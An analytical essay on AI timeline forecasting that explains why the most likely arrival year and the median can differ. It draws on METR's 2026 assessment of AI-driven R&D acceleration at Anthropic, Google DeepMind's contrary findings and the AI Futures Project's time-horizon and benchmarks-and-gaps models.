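Growth in compute and staff is comparatively easy to project, but a forecast based on it can still be too early if the milestone requires something else. According to 80,000 Hours, the strongest objection to early AGI is that AI may remain poor at long, ill-defined tasks that depend on a lot of context. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks because nobody can check the results quickly, and the training data contains few examples of them. If coding is half of a software engineer's work and AI makes that half ten times as fast, the engineer becomes only about 1.8 times as productive. If AI stayed poor at these tasks, people would remain the bottleneck in most jobs, including much of science.

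Tadepalli points out that evidence of faster AI research is of little use in forecasting the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. People with long timelines often expect that step to depend on collecting data in fields outside AI research. The median and the most likely year might then coincide for the first milestone, while the forecast for the second has a long tail. Someone who expects automated researchers to solve the data problem quickly would give the second milestone a much shorter tail.

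A missing idea could cause a longer delay. In the 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that language models could not do most human jobs because they did not keep learning from experience as employees do, and he saw no obvious way to fix this. Even ideas that look simple in hindsight can take time. About two years passed between the launch of GPT-4 and the release of OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason on problems with checkable answers. According to 80,000 Hours, a new driver of progress has appeared every one or two years, but advances as fundamental as deep learning have come only about once a decade. If transformative AI requires one more advance that fundamental, and such advances arrive at random an average of once a decade, the median wait is about seven years even if everything else is ready.

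Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Patel's essay that the missing ability would not take that long. He argued that once AI could do the coding, algorithmic research would speed up, and an innovation that intuitively seemed to belong in 2032 would arrive in the same year as the automated coders. AI has also overcome past obstacles sooner than experts expected. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text-trained model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months GPT-3.5 could say fairly consistently that the object would move. But LeCun's example was a single piece of common sense, and learning on the job for months may be a different kind of problem.

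Wars and economic crises affect the distribution in another way, because the chance that one has happened grows with time. In February 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25%, or about 6% a year. 80,000 Hours expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips. At that rate, the chance of an invasion is only about 6% during 2027 but 43% by the end of 2035. The risk therefore takes little probability from 2027 but delays AI in many more of the futures where it would have arrived in the 2030s. The mode stays about where it was, and the tail becomes longer.

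Such a shock would probably delay AI for some years without stopping it. Companies could keep using the chips they had already installed, and new factories in the United States might restore supply within a couple of years. A war could even increase investment in AI, as governments looked for an advantage. According to the article, most of the obstacles likewise seem surmountable eventually, but they could push AGI into the late 2030s.

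Delays also make further delays longer. In the reply about smearing quoted earlier, AI Futures Project explained that it projects slower growth in compute and human labour further into the future. If AI arrives late, progress will therefore usually have slowed by then. Suppose a forecaster may be wrong, in either direction, about how much progress is still needed, by the amount now made in a year. At the present speed, that error moves the arrival date by one year, but at a third of that speed it moves the date by three. Late arrival dates are therefore more spread out than early ones, even if the uncertainty about the progress needed is symmetrical.

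New evidence does not always make a forecast narrower. AI Futures Project expected to be slightly more confident after another year of data if timelines shortened or stayed about the same, but possibly less confident if they lengthened. News of slower progress moves the forecast into the years of slow growth, where the same uncertainty covers a longer period. The median can then move later by more than the news alone would account for.

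Forecasters who add several years for unknown obstacles can easily count them twice, since an all-things-considered forecast may already allow for them. Unknown factors can also speed up progress, as reasoning models did in 2024, when many observers thought progress was slowing. But even if good and bad surprises were equally likely, they would stretch the late side of the distribution more, because a nearby date leaves little room for early arrival.

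### A deliberate slowdown

The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone using them to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive has to account for the chance of one.

Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 55% chance if there is no slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules out 2027. All the figures here are invented.

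| Year | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 55% | 0% | 38.5% |
| 2028 | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| 2029 | 10% | 15% | 11.5% |
| Later or never | 15% | 75% | 33% |

The combined probability for 2027 is 0.7 × 55% = 38.5%, which is still the highest of any year, so 2027 remains the mode. But the cumulative probability now doesn't reach 50% until 2028, so the median moves to that year. The forecaster can therefore believe both that transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive in 2027 if companies press ahead and that the median is 2028.

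A much smaller chance of a slowdown would have the same effect. If the forecaster gives 2027 a 55% probability without a slowdown, any chance of one above about 9% brings the combined figure below 50%. If that probability is 80%, the chance of a slowdown has to exceed 37.5%. So when a forecast only just puts the median in the most likely year, even a modest chance of political action moves the median past that year.

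A probable slowdown can delay the mode as well as the median if it is short. A long or indefinite slowdown spreads probability over many later years, none of which is likely to overtake 2027, while a short one concentrates it in a few. If there were an even chance of a slowdown that ruled out 2027, that year would have a 27.5% chance. In the table's no-slowdown case, 2028 has 20%, which contributes 10 points to its overall chance. The most likely year would therefore become 2028 if the chance of arrival that year, given a slowdown, were more than 35%.

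Multiplying 55% by the 70% chance of no slowdown is correct if 55% is the forecaster's probability for 2027 in futures without a slowdown. It can be misleading if 55% is instead the probability assuming every company goes as fast as it can. Governments and companies are more likely to intervene when progress is alarmingly fast, so slowdowns would be most common in the futures that would otherwise have produced an early arrival. If the chance of a slowdown is 40% in those futures, the probability of 2027 is 33% instead of 38.5%, even if the overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%.

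Some people are already calling for this kind of intervention. Lifland and colleagues urge companies to pause or substantially "pace" frontier development, and Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If such efforts succeed, they will delay the milestone without changing the conditional forecast.

A call for a slowdown is weak evidence that one will happen, and an agreement might not hold. If only one company paused, another could reach the milestone nearly as soon. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is harder to arrange than a decision by a single laboratory. 80,000 Hours suggests that a severe regulatory crackdown could delay AI considerably but would probably not stop it for good, because the military and economic advantages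 are so large. These objections are reasons to assume a smaller chance of a slowdown, or a shorter one, but not a chance of zero. If a forecast already assumes development as fast as is technically feasible, deliberate choices can only make the arrival date later.

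## The case that speed-ups close or reverse the gap

AI can replace some human researchers, which would ease one of the shortages behind the argument for a late median. That argument assumes that AI research will run short of chips, money and people. If AI does most of the research, each software improvement adds to the supply of researchers, and the years after 2028 could bring more progress than the years before. That would make late arrival dates less likely and move the median back towards the most likely year.

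### The feedback and the growth law

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better ways of training. Better training methods produce a better model, which does the next round of research faster. If this loop keeps accelerating without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In the debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the rough scale as perhaps ten years of progress in six months, with the loop continuing through many orders of magnitude before it dies down. An explosion is not inevitable, because each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas.

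A growth law from the economics of innovation weighs these two effects against each other:

g = θ × L^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the level of AI software, g is its proportional growth rate, L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the pace by 24% unless labour grows.

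With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much labour. L is then proportional to A, and the law becomes

g = constant × A^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the usual measure of returns to intelligence. Researchers can check it against history because, when growth is steady, the software doubles r times for each doubling of research labour.

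With β at 0.4 and r at 1.25, each doubling of the software takes about 7% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the pace is twice what it was at the start. With the same β, it would be 16 times the original pace if r were 2, and a little over half if r were 0.8. An r of 2 therefore produces something like an explosion, but if r is only slightly above 1, a forecaster might hardly notice the acceleration for several doublings.

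Nobody knows whether r is above 1. The research institute Epoch AI estimated it in 2024 for several kinds of software and found values on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%.

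Even a good historical estimate of r would leave it uncertain whether a software intelligence explosion would accelerate, because companies in the past added researchers and chips together, while in such an explosion only labour grows quickly. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, a historical r of 1.5 falls to 0.75 when compute is fixed. But doubling A might more than double the labour supply, since AI researchers would become more skilled as well as needing less compute to run. If labour grows as A^k, the loop accelerates when k × r exceeds 1, so an r of 0.75 would be enough if k were above 1.33.

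Long before language models could do research, Ramez Naam argued for low returns in the essay *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, because the difficulty of designing a mind may grow much faster than the mind's intelligence. If the total work required rises with the square of A, for instance, then λ is 1, β is 2 and r is only 0.5. AI that did its own research would keep improving, but each doubling would take twice as long as the last. Whether the objection holds depends on how steeply the difficulty rises, which the estimates of r are meant to measure.

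### Which futures the feedback reaches

A speed-up that starts today and applies equally to every future changes the scale of a forecast but not its shape. If the most likely date is three years away and the median is seven, doubling the pace makes them 1.5 and 3.5 years away. The gap shrinks from four years to two, but it doesn't close. Speed-ups that start later, or that help some futures more than others, can also change the forecast's shape, which may narrow the gap further or widen it.

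Suppose again that a forecaster measures the distance to transformative AI in years of progress at the present pace. The forecaster assigns the first eleven years probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 3%, which leaves 15% for anything further away. The second column of the table below gives the arrival dates if the pace never changes. In the third, AI doubles the pace from the start of 2028 in every future. In the fourth, AI doubles it only in futures where transformative AI was at most four years of progress away, perhaps because present methods are nearly sufficient there.

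| Year | No speed-up | Speed-up in every future | Speed-up in near futures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 22% | 12% |
| 2030 | 12% | 15% | 0% |
| 2031 | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 2032 | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Later or never | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| **Mode** | 2029 | 2028 | 2028 |
| **Median** | 2031 | 2029 | 2031 |

The speed-up makes 2028 the most likely year in both cases. If it applies to every future, the median moves from 2031 to 2029 and the gap shrinks from two years to one, but if it applies only to the near futures, the median stays in 2031 and the gap grows to three years. (The last column has an empty year because of the sharp cut-off at four years, which would be smoother in a more realistic forecast.) A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI will speed up AI research therefore has to consider which futures the speed-up applies to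 before concluding that it brings the median closer to the mode.

Closing the gap completely in this example would take a stronger effect, with the pace rising about fourfold in every future from the start of 2028. That year would then receive 47 percentage points, and the running total would pass 50% during it.

The most likely year can fall after the median if a strong speed-up comes late. At the present pace, the probability reaches 52% by the end of 2031, so the median is 2031. A sixfold speed-up from the start of 2032 would put the next 33 percentage points in that year, making it the most likely one. This can happen only for a milestone that AI has a good chance of reaching before the speed-up begins. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is unlikely to meet that condition, because AI will probably automate AI research, and so start the speed-up, before it surpasses experts in every other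 field.

The feedback is probably weaker in futures where the milestone arrives late. Suppose a forecaster thinks that strong and weak feedback are equally likely, and that the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if the feedback is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. If 2030 ends without the milestone, the chance that the feedback is strong falls from 50% to 22%. The tail of the forecast then consists mostly of futures in which AI contributes little to its own improvement, either because r is low or because AI cannot do the research at all.

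Automating research later also has an advantage, because a company that does so in 2035 will probably own many more chips than it would have in 2027, and can therefore run more AI researchers and experiments. The tail can shorten even if the loop does not accelerate. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson expects that full automation alone would make progress two to three times as fast. The earlier estimate from 80,000 Hours was that slower growth in compute would stretch two years of progress to between three and five. Doubling the pace would bring that back to between 1.5 and 2.5 years, so a modest speed-up might roughly cancel the slowdown, provided that the shortage of chips did not also hold back the AI researchers.

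The effect is larger for TED-AI than for the Automated Coder (AC), because most of the speed-up comes after AI has taken over the coding. Suppose AC arrives at the start of 2028 and TED-AI would take another 2 to 12 years at the present pace, arriving between 2030 and 2040. If automation makes progress four times as fast, TED-AI arrives between mid-2028 and 2031, which narrows the uncertainty about the second stage from 10 years to 2.5.

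The speed-up does much less to shorten the wait for AC itself. If AC arrives only in 2040, the same calculation puts TED-AI between mid-2040 and 2043. The TED-AI forecast therefore has nearly the same shape as the AC forecast, including any late tail. Partial automation can also shorten that tail, but only if AI speeds up research substantially before it can replace the engineers. Until recently, there was little direct evidence that it does.

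### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks with access to the company's internal data. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

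The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's estimate between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

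The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the past year had brought roughly as much benchmark progress as the previous two.

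The interval covers only statistical error, and METR judged that the true figure could easily be near 1.3 or 3. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large. It may also be lower because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

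Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's newest internal models. On the public models alone, a sceptic could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos was released, with no lasting change of pace. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

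METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It was confident that training compute was not the cause, since compute had not been growing any faster. But METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the present, not the whole period. Lifland and colleagues convert the two figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and use it to update their model.

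Outsiders cannot check whether AI caused the acceleration. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The public evidence is therefore fairly good for the acceleration but much weaker for its cause, and the shape of a forecast depends on the cause. If a one-off improvement in training produced the higher pace, progress may continue at that pace, but if AI produced it, better AI should increase it further.

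In a comment on the report, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested a one-off cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then kept that pace. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused the second change, one might expect the leading company to be moving at four times the original pace by now. Instead, each company has doubled its pace once. Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

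This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's conclusion about the present, but the reasons for that conclusion are redacted. A forecaster who accepts nostalgebraist's reading should move both the mode and the median closer to today without assuming any further acceleration, which shrinks the gap between them roughly in proportion.

### What the assessment implies about returns

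Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, and only algorithmic progress has sped up. To double the total, algorithms must now advance three times as fast if they used to provide half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they provided two-thirds.

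Algorithmic research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute has not grown faster, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms, which would require four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the figure rises to perhaps tenfold by now. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally put the increase in labour at about twelvefold.

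In the growth law, these figures suggest that λ is only about 0.5 when labour alone grows, but that AI can increase L very quickly. The higher pace is hard to sustain because when A grows faster, the penalty A^(−β) grows faster too, so L has to keep growing at a higher rate just to hold the new pace. A one-off tenfold increase would speed up progress temporarily, after which it would fall back towards its old rate. The tail of a forecast shortens permanently only if the AI researchers keep improving. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

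METR's findings lead Davidson to update strongly on the date of full automation, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised. The update on the chance of an explosion afterwards is only moderate. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: a more capable model supplies more labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model.

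The evidence is strongest for the first stage, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. In the notation above, k looks higher than before. For the second stage, a twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the view, which Davidson had seen economists defend, that slow growth in compute would block any gain. Compute could still become a bottleneck a little later, and some new algorithms may work only at scales that companies have not reached. The third stage also looks slightly stronger, partly because methods such as reinforcement learning made progress easier than researchers expected.

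Whether or not AI caused the speed-up, some part of the loop is stronger than it seemed. Davidson points out that if AI added little labour, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which is evidence for the third stage.

Davidson's two updates affect different parts of a forecast. Earlier automation makes the AC and Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) dates earlier. A higher chance of explosion shortens the wait between SAR and TED-AI. A forecaster who accepts the first update much more than the second should have a mode and median close together for SAR but a longer tail for TED-AI.

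METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But according to Chan and Huamani, METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might soon change. The benchmarks cover tasks that a computer can grade. A company's models could improve twice as fast on those tasks but at the old rate on vague, months-long projects, and the longest forecasts may depend on progress on such projects.

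### Google DeepMind's conflicting evidence

A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind, another leading company, reported contrary evidence. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capability had risen only at a steady rate. The model Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment. FutureSearch adds that Argon had reached neither of the company's critical capability levels for automating or accelerating AI research, and gives a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its lower alert thresholds by the end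 of 2027.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. This may not contradict the October report, because AI can be a major factor in faster releases before it measurably affects the long-run trend. A company may also be more willing to credit its AI in an interview than in a safety assessment. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, although it describes a slightly earlier period.

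If both companies measured correctly, AI assistance can double the pace at Anthropic and do little at Google DeepMind. The two may use their models very differently, and Anthropic's internal models may be better at research. Still, this difference weakens the claim that the feedback follows automatically once AI writes most of the code, because AI wrote most of the code at Google DeepMind too.

The milestone arrives when the first company reaches it, so strong feedback at one company is enough for an early date. Google DeepMind's experience matters more for the late tail of the forecast. If Anthropic's speed-up fades, or was never due to AI, Google DeepMind's steady trend is a reasonable guide to how fast progress would be.

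### Whether mathematics is a guide to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, whose 2025 essay argued for "this decade or bust", has moved towards the speed-up case. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI would match the best human researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected automated research to then fit so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field soon afterwards.

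On that reasoning, AI does the research before limits on compute matter much, which removes much of the tail of later dates that Patel described in 2025.

Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of users increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures measure how much the companies use AI but give little indication of how much faster the research goes, so they are weaker evidence than METR's.

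AI's progress in mathematics influenced Patel more. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, where it can find many results people have missed through persistence and broad knowledge of neighbouring fields. One example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Researchers already had its main ingredients, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years sooner.

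In an essay on mathematics that Patel quotes, Toby Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. If AI research also needs new questions, automated researchers might quickly exhaust the improvements that current methods allow and then stall.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new theory is often worth more to them than a list of solved conjectures. A company mostly wants a training method that gives better results, whether or not anyone can explain it. This is a fair answer for the next few years of improvements, but it is less convincing for the longest forecasts, which assume that some necessary idea lies outside the present methods.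 Ord's doubt is therefore compatible with an early peak in the forecast, and mainly supports keeping some probability on later dates.

A related objection, which Cindy Wu raised in a comment, is that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can pursue without gaming them. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that researchers developed on narrow tests have also spread widely. The transformer was built for translation, and reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding problems.

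Wu also asked where the data would come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in other fields, so AI might be able to take it over. But the study covers only pre-training, so it does not show that AI could produce the data for jobs where success takes months to judge.

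Patel concedes that present models are still worse than people at most jobs. One reader who uses AI daily at work reported seeing nothing like the claimed progress, and Patel agreed that weak learning abilities limit the usefulness of current systems. Patel's argument requires only that AI become very good at machine-learning research, which would then improve everything else in a year by as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-6. If AI does become that good at research but does not bring such rapid improvement elsewhere, SAR comes soon and TED-AI may still be far off.

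### An explosion or a long wait

Of the factors that affect the date, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree most about the feedback. In the debate Patel hosted, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and might otherwise come in 2028 or 2029. That makes 2027 both the most likely year and the median. He expects, with some uncertainty, a large acceleration afterwards, and thinks that current weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly.

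Even on Kokotajlo's figures, the median for later milestones could fall after the most likely year. If there is a 52% chance of full automation in 2027 and an invented 70% chance that TED-AI then follows before the end of that year, TED-AI has a 36% chance of arriving in 2027. That could easily make 2027 the most likely year, but the median would be later.

Erdil gave a software-only explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because the evidence did not justify high confidence that the feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude on a fixed amount of compute. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 despite high expectations for 2027, when Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

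A simple mixture shows how such a view could produce an early mode. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an explosion brings transformative AI in 2027 and a 10% chance that it does so in 2028. Another 30% is spread evenly over the twelve years from 2029 to 2040, which gives each of them 2.5%. The most likely years are then 2027 and 2028, but the median is the end of 2040.

This is an illustration, not Erdil's forecast, because Erdil gave the two figures for different milestones and didn't name a most likely year. The early peak also depends on using the higher end of the range. If the chance of an explosion is 10% spread evenly over three years, each year gets about 3.3%. Reaching 50% by the end of 2040 then takes another 40 percentage points over eleven years, or about 3.6 a year, so the early years are no longer the most likely.

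In the first version, the hazard rate is 10% in 2027 and about 11% in 2028, then drops to 3% in 2029. It drops because the forecaster has ruled out the fast futures after two years without an explosion, not because anything has slowed down. A forecast can therefore have an early peak and a long tail even if chips, money and staff never run short.

The median of such a forecast depends heavily on the chance of an explosion. In the next table, the explosion again comes in 2027 or 2028, and the remaining probability is spread evenly from 2029 to 2060.

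| Chance of an explosion in 2027–28 | Chance in each of those years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2043 |
| 20% | 10% | 2040 |
| 35% | 17.5% | 2036 |
| 45% | 22.5% | 2031 |
| 55% | 27.5% | 2028 |

The most likely years are 2027 and 2028 in every row, while the median varies by 15 years. Patel says Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the difference between about 20% and somewhat more than 50% was not huge, and that either figure called for a serious plan. In this example, that difference moves the median from 2040 to 2028.

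The table treats the slow path as fixed, which probably makes the long medians too late. Even without an explosion, AI could double or triple the pace of research, as Davidson expects, and that would shorten the slow path after 2028. If the slow path ran at twice the assumed speed from 2029, the 80% in the second row would cover 16 years instead of 32, at 5% a year, and the median would fall at the end of 2034. The gap would be about half as long, but 2027 and 2028 would still be the most likely years.

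## How the AI Futures Project's models produce their shape

In the AI Futures Project's models, growth in compute and staff slows while AI does more and more of the research. The group publishes its settings, so readers can trace the most likely year, the median and the tail back to particular assumptions.

### The time-horizon model

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used two models to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extends METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then new, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

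The forecaster first decides how long the horizon has to become. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but raised this to 10 years on METR's tasks, partly because they come with better feedback than real work. The 80% range was one month to 1,200 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, getting from 15 minutes to 10 years takes about 16 doublings. Lifland expected each doubling to take 4.5 months at the pace of early 2025.

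The forecaster then estimates how likely that pace is to last. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doublings, 45% to a superexponential trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a trend in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three trends 50%, 40% and 10%. The next table applies the steady and superexponential trends to Lifland's range of required horizons.

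| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if doublings are steady | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 | 42 | 28 |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23 | 104 | 41 |

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the range for the required horizon spreads the arrival dates over more than five years. If the doublings accelerate, the same range spreads them over 13 months, and even an infinite horizon would be reached in only 45 months, in December 2028. The accelerating runs therefore cluster in the early peak, while the other runs make up most of the tail.

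Lifland added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. In the model, AI also speeds up the research. Lifland assumed that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, and that the speedup would build gradually until then.

With every parameter at its median, the model gives January 2027 if the trend accelerates and September 2028 if it is steady. The figures in the table imply that without any help from AI, those dates would be roughly mid-2028 and mid-2031. AI's help makes the date about a year and a half earlier if the trend accelerates and almost three years earlier if it is steady, so it shortens the tail more than it moves the peak.

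### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

The other model starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between those tasks and the real job. Lifland's and the FutureSearch forecasters' estimates are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
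| Longer tasks | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75, which helps explain why the model's median was 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch.

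Almost all of these estimates are lognormal, so they are skewed even without assumptions about chips or staff. Lifland's median for the cost and speed gap is 6.9 months, but the most likely length, calculated from the formula for a lognormal's mode, is about three weeks. The simulation assumes that the gaps are strongly correlated, so a run with one very long gap tends to have others, and long delays do not average out. The model also halves the growth rate of compute from 2029 and slows the human contribution to research from about 2028, which lengthens the tail further.

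Lifland revised both models in May 2025 after suggestions from a commenter, Peter Johnson, and published the most likely years next to the medians.

| Lifland's model runs | Mode | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizon, May | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
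| Benchmarks and gaps, May | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The revisions moved the medians by 18 and 15 months but the most likely years by a year at most, so the gap between them grew. Most of the change came from correcting how the April version handled diminishing returns to research, which had led it to overestimate how much time AI's help would save. The correction added 13 months to the median of the time-horizon model and 8 months to that of the other model. It affected the medians more than the most likely years because the runs in the middle and the tail had relied more on AI's help.

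Lifland's own median in April 2025 was 2030, later than either model's. Lifland had adjusted for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, and had given more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which had the later median. In December, Lifland wrote in the AI Futures Project's account of its new model that the adjustment came from an instinct to allow for unknown unknowns, and that 2030 now looked more accurate than December 2028. The May corrections support this, since they moved the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median close to 2030.

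### Johnson's test of the starting point

In the runs described earlier, the critic Johnson changed only the time horizon that AI had already reached. The mode stayed at about 2027 or 2028, while the median ranged from 2027 to 2035. Another commenter noted that even with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the model gave about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year, though one would expect a forecast to depend heavily on the starting horizon.

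The superexponential rule makes the milestone's date much less sensitive to the starting time horizon. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the extra ones delay the milestone by more than 13 years. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they delay it by only about eight months, because the late doublings take almost no time.

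Johnson argued that the superexponential runs, with 40–45% of the weight, effectively determined everything from the 5th percentile to the 50th. The arithmetic supports this, because if 45% of runs arrive early, only another 5% of all runs have to arrive as early for the median to be early too. Current abilities and the required horizon then matter mainly for the later half of the forecast.

Besides citing the expected slowdown around 2029, Lifland argued that similar 10th percentiles were reasonable if a superexponential trend was possible at all, but conceded that the results were probably wrong for very short starting horizons. A forecaster who thought AI could manage only nanosecond tasks should also think strong acceleration much less likely, but the model kept the chance at 45% whatever the starting horizon. In the May version, the time-horizon model starts out superexponential in only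 25% of runs, and the chance of switching to such a trend rises as the horizon grows. These changes moved its median five months later.

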